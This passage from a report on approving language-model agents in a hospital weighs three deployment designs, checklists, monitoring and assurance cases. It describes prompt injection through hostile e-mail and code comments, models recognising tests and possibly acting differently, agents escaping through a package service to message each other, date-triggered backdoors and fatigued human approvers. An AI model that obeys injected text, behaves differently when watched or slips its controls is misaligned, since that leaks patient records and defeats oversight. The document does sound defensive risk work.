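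Cox's colouring creates a different problem for the hospital. The bottom row, for the least likely events, is entirely green, even where severity is greatest. If managers thought a leak of every patient's record was very unlikely, a correctly coloured matrix would show it as acceptable. This is mathematically correct, because the true likelihood could be almost zero. But the hospital has no test that could show the likelihood is that low for prompt injection, so the green cell would reflect little more than the managers' confidence.

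Better methods exist where people can check their ratings against events. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a more coherent way for forecasters to use matrices and evaluate the resulting warnings. A weather service soon finds out whether a storm arrived, but a hospital makes few decisions like this one and may never learn that a record leaked.

Unlike scores, hard stops can't rank two designs that both pass. Somebody also has to decide what each stop covers, and a stop that covers too much will block useful tools. The hospital can apply the stops first and then use scores to decide which of the remaining designs needs the most careful review.

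### The three hospital designs

The answers below assume that design C's model runs on site and that general practitioners still send letters as free text, so a form can't replace the model. All figures in the rest of the section are illustrative.

| Question | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious adversary | Provider | Another user | Author of a hostile e-mail |
| What remains | Provider's caches and logs, under contract | Traces of past letters in the weights | Search index and notes |
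| Origin | Fixed version from a known provider | Signed weights in a safe format | Signed weights in a safe format |
| Tools | None | None | Records, e-mail and calendar |
| Hardware | Provider's, without attestation | Hospital's | Hospital's |
| Outcome | Read, with no way to send data out | Keep out | Keep out as drawn |

#### Design A

The hospital signs the agreement that HIPAA requires and accepts the model provider's access to the letters. The model has no tools, and the clinician sees each summary beside the original letter. The model in Design A may therefore read the letters.

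This depends on what the clinicians do. Suppose the hospital receives 50,000 letters a year and the model leaves something important out of one summary in 500, or 100 summaries a year. If clinicians open every letter and notice 95% of the omissions, they miss five. If they open only half the letters, they miss about 53. A hospital that would tolerate ten missed omissions a year needs its clinicians to open about 95% of the letters. It can check how many they open in its software's logs.

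If they open fewer than 95%, the hospital is relying on the model and should keep it outside the trust boundary until it makes fewer mistakes. If they open at least 95%, the summaries may not save much time. A month's trial would show whether they save enough to justify using a model.

The outcome would also reverse if the hospital decided that the provider's staff must not be able to read the letters. The contract would then no longer be enough, and the hospital would have to find a provider with an attested enclave or give up design A.

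#### Design B

Design B does well on origin, tools and hardware. Before fine-tuning the model on 50,000 past letters, the hospital plants one random nine-digit number in ten of them. Afterwards, the model ranks that number as the 60th most likely of a billion possibilities, an exposure of about 24, which is far too high to be chance. An attacker who could see the model's probabilities would need at most 60 guesses to find it.

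Clerks from every department will use the model, and most of them have no right to read letters to the HIV clinic. The hospital therefore stops at the question about what remains. In a weighted score, the model's good origin and lack of tools could have made up for this problem.

The simplest change is to leave out the fine-tuning. If clinicians found 91% of the fine-tuned model's summaries acceptable and 89% of the original model's, using the original would lower the acceptance rate by two percentage points and keep patients' letters out of the weights. The original model could then read letters under the same conditions as in design A, but without a provider.

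Design B could also pass with the fine-tuning if one clinic trained the model only on its own letters and limited its use to staff who could already open all of them. The clinic would have to protect the weights like patient records, and the design would fail again as soon as someone shared the model with another department.

#### Design C

As drawn, design C reads strangers' e-mail, can search every record and can send text out. If attackers sent 10,000 hostile e-mails over the life of the system and one in 1,000 worked, about ten records would leak. A better model might reduce that to one. In either case, the hospital stops at the question about tools, because nothing outside the model would prevent the leak.

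The hospital then splits the work in the way Meta's rule allows. The model only turns each letter into a short form, and ordinary software checks the form and finds a free slot. A reference monitor allows one new booking for that patient and blocks everything else. Cancellations go to a clerk. The confirmation contains only the date, time and place, and goes to the contact details already on the patient's record.

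This version can act through the monitor. If 1% of the 10,000 hostile e-mails still produced a false booking, clerks would have to cancel 100 appointments and some patients would wait longer, but the model would have no way to send a patient's record to a stranger. A hospital that treats the Five Eyes agencies' advice on sensitive data as binding would still have to reject the design.

A small, well-meant request could undo the decision. Suppose patients complain that the confirmations are curt, and a manager asks to have the model search their records and add a friendly sentence about preparing for the visit. The model would again have private data, text from outsiders and a way to send out its own words, and the hospital would have to keep it outside the trust boundary until someone removed one of the three.

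## Where checklists fall short

Nobody has tested the hospital's procedure as a whole, so it's uncertain whether working through the questions would make decisions safer. The best evidence on checklists in general comes from surgery, where one large study found large gains and another found almost none.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items for the team to confirm around an operation. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced it at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The rate of deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks.

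Starting in July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the checklist with about 106,000 after it. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both.

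The Ontario checklist may still have saved lives. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. A fall as large as the one at Haynes's eight hospitals, where the odds dropped by almost half, is very unlikely.

Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, and about 61% of the operations didn't involve a hospital stay, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Urbach and colleagues also point out that the other studies with gains as large as Haynes's combined the checklist with team training or a broader safety system. Those additions can't fully explain the difference, because 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort.

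Staff may also have filled in the form without doing what it described. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Such reports are unlikely to be accurate, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014), which draws on an editorial by Dr Leape of Harvard.

Longwoods published an objection to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions by people who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada and so had a stake in its success. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so other changes could have affected both results.

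The contrast shows that the same kind of checklist can come with very different results, and that a completed form is weak evidence that anyone is safer. The hospital can't infer from it whether a checklist for language models would work. A surgical team can confirm most items on the spot, and hospitals count their deaths, but a leaked record may never be discovered. Surgeons also don't face an opponent who looks for whatever the list left out.

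### Answers that expire

A checklist answer describes the system as it was when someone filled in the form. Suppose the hospital's form has ten answers, and each has an independent 5% chance of becoming false in any month. The chance that all ten are still true would be about 60% after one month and 5% after six. Most of the changes might be harmless, but someone would have to check the system again to know.

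A supplier can make a checklist answer false by changing a default setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that a model, rather than the user, would review individual actions by default. In October, Anthropic said it would make the same change in most of its Claude apps. If a hospital department had written "a person approves every action" on its form, that answer could have become false even if nobody at the hospital had changed the software. Administrators could lock the old setting, but someone had to know that the hospital's approval depended on it.

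An approval can also become riskier even if the agent doesn't change. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the company evaluates the agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually begin to rely on its output, so a later break-in does more damage than one on the first day.

The hospital can give each checklist answer an owner and an expiry date. An answer about who published the weights might stay valid for a year, while a list of connected tools might need checking every month.

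### Answers nobody can check

Suppose the hospital asks a supplier whether it deletes letters after each request. The supplier says yes, and the hospital writes "yes" on its form. Anyone who reads the form later may think the hospital verified this, when it only recorded the supplier's claim.

A supplier's assurance that it deletes letters on time is weak evidence if nearly every supplier would give it. Suppose 20% of suppliers keep letters longer than they should, and 90% of those would still say they delete them on time, perhaps because they had forgotten about an old log. If all the other suppliers say the same, the assurance lowers the hospital's estimate of the risk only from 20% to about 18%.

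The form could record whether each answer comes from the hospital's own test, an auditor's report or the supplier's word. Where it has only the supplier's word, the hospital can plan as if the answer were no, for example by removing patients' names before sending the letters. It can't reject every unverified claim, because then it could hardly use a hosted model.

### Parts that pass separately and fail together

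The hospital might approve two agents in different months. One reads general enquiries from strangers and writes notes in a shared folder, but can't open patient records or send messages. The other can search records and send text messages, but reads only instructions from staff. Each satisfies Meta's rule about combining properties.

Then somebody lets the second agent read the shared folder. The answers on each approval form are still true of the agent it covers, but a stranger's instruction can now pass from an e-mail to a note, and from the note to an agent that can send a patient's record by text message.

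*AgentKernel* describes a similar scenario in software development. An agent reviewing a code change reads a comment with a hidden instruction, and the agent's summary goes into memory. Another agent later retrieves the summary, treats it as trusted, and releases malicious code. The paper uses the scenario to promote its own operating system, but each step is plausible without that system.

A single agent can cause the same problem through a series of permitted actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A clerk might reasonably allow an agent to e-mail a file called "Tuesday" to a transport contractor, not knowing that the agent had just filled it with the HIV clinic's appointments.

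Checking every combination of agents soon becomes impossible, since ten approved agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider component-by-component analysis insufficient. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding harm caused by interactions between parts that may each work correctly. A hospital without specialists could at least keep one diagram of all its agents and treat any new connection between them as a new design. This only works if anyone who might connect agents, for example by sharing a folder, knows the diagram exists.

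### Threats that nobody listed

People base checklists on the dangers they know about. The same agencies warn that OWASP's list of risks and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks unique to agents.

Before OpenAI's agents escaped through the service that supplied their software packages, a reviewer could easily have asked whether the packages were safe but not whether agents could use the service to leave messages for each other.

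Adding a question after each incident helps prevent a repeat of the same attack, but it makes the list longer, and people may take less care over a long list. Limits that work without identifying the attack are more useful. If the model's computer has no route to the outside, an attacker who finds a new way to trick the model still can't use it to send data over the network. The hospital must then be right about which routes exist, and OpenAI was wrong about this in its own case.

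### Tests that don't predict use

A model may do well on the hospital's test letters and badly on real ones, which can be longer, poorly scanned or full of local abbreviations. It might also recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

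The choice of records may have helped the models. Tools appeared in about 24% of the test records and 44% of the real ones, so a model could have done better than chance partly by recognising the type of task. Asking a model whether a record is a test could also make it notice something it would otherwise have ignored. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and real ones, so the distinction doesn't depend entirely on asking.

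Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently as a result. They do cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed. These findings make a perfect test score less reassuring, but they don't justify assuming that every model behaves well only because it is being tested.

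The hospital can reduce the problem by checking a random sample of the model's ordinary work after it is finished, so the model has no separate test to recognise. But a small sample, like the weekly set of fictional letters, will probably miss rare failures.

### Approval by tired people

Several of the hospital's safeguards rely on a clerk to confirm the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic tested this kind of safeguard with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a study environment. In each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

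Anthropic published these results to support auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. That might explain a low refusal rate, but not why the rate fell during the session.

An independent study had a less extreme result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

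| How people controlled the assistant | Requests per person | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| They approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| They set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, so getting fewer requests evidently didn't make them stricter.

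The session in Yan's study took about 11 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue. Nobody's money was at stake either, and some of the extra actions looked helpful. It was hardly careless, for example, to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, as most participants did.

Real incidents also involve poor review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that poor user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the action was approved automatically, and 31 involved approval requests that didn't make a command's effect clear.

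If 100 false bookings reached the hospital's clerks, they would stop 17 at a refusal rate of 17% and five at a rate of 5%. Clerks understand bookings better than most people understand computer commands, so they may stop more. The hospital can find out by occasionally inserting fictional wrong bookings and counting how many the clerks catch.

A system can also ask its users for approval less often, and about decisions they can judge. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably just unhelpful, but the gap suggests people look harder at a whole plan than at one more command.

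#### Two officials disagree

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, two American officials disagreed about whether people can oversee agents constantly. As MeriTalk reports, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, because of cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let the tools do the work and report back, but restrict their privileges and monitor them continuously.

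The studies above support Rojas's position on routine actions, because a clerk who approves nearly everything adds delay but little protection. They give little reason to remove people from rare, irreversible decisions. Phogat's phrase could also mean that someone supervises the agent without approving each step, in which case the two officials disagree less than they seem to.

### Approving again after a change

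The hospital can list the changes that cancel an approval. Besides a new model, tool or contract, the list should include a changed default, a new group of users, a connection to another agent and a newly published attack on a similar system.

If such changes happened 30 times a year and each review took two people one day, the hospital would spend 60 days of staff time a year on one system. Repeating only the affected questions would take less time, but somebody has to judge correctly which ones are affected. Reviewers can also tire of repeated forms, just as clerks tire of repeated bookings. A change can trigger a review only if the hospital hears about it, and a hosted provider may make changes without telling its customers.

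### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring can reveal unannounced changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to monitor an agent's tool calls, memory and privilege changes as well as its answers. They also admit that the logs are huge and repetitive, and that some tools operate where they can't be monitored.

False alarms may be the biggest drawback of monitoring an agent. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about ten false alarms a day and one correct alarm every 11 days. Staff would review roughly 110 false alarms for each correct alarm, and might well start dismissing all of them.

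The logs can also contain patients' data, so they need the same protection as the records. A monitor can keep a record from leaving the hospital only if it can stop the action first, because an alarm afterward can't bring the record back.

### Releasing in stages

The Five Eyes agencies recommend phased deployment. In design C, the model might first fill in forms that nobody uses, then draft bookings for the clerks at one clinic, and then make bookings there through the monitor. A mistake in an early stage affects few patients, and the hospital can return to the previous stage.

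This causes delay and double work for the hospital, since clerks keep doing the job while the model is being tested. The early stages also provide less evidence than they seem to. If 300 bookings go through without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 bookings without a serious error.

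A trial without incidents is even weaker evidence that the system is safe from attackers, who may not notice it until it covers the whole hospital. A backdoor set to activate on a certain date could also pass every stage before then.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. When the argument is about safety, people often call it a safety case. For the revised design C, the main claim might be that a stranger's e-mail can't make the system disclose a patient's record. The hospital would have to support at least four smaller claims.

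| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's form can hold only a patient number and a specialty | Tests of the software that checks the form | Someone adds a box for comments |
| The monitor checks every request | A code review by someone outside the project | A second route to the booking system |
| Confirmations go only to the contact details on the record | The monitor's rules and a sample of sent messages | A stranger gets the contact details changed |
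| No other agent can use the model's output | The diagram of all the hospital's agents | An agent that nobody recorded |

This shows why the hospital believes each answer and which changes would make that answer wrong, which a ticked checklist does not. Readers can also see where the only evidence is a supplier's claim.

Writing the case could take weeks, and it needs people who understand both the software and the clinic. These people usually want the project to go ahead, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for reasons to stop. An independent reader helps but adds to the cost. The argument can still omit a threat that nobody thought of. It can also sound stronger than it is. If it depends on four independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%.

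Li and colleagues add that a safety case based on a test the model can recognise has to allow for the model behaving differently in use. Evaluation awareness weakens this case very little, because none of the four claims above depends on the model behaving well. A case for letting a model mark letters "routine" with nobody reading them would be much harder to defend, because it would depend almost entirely on tests of the model.
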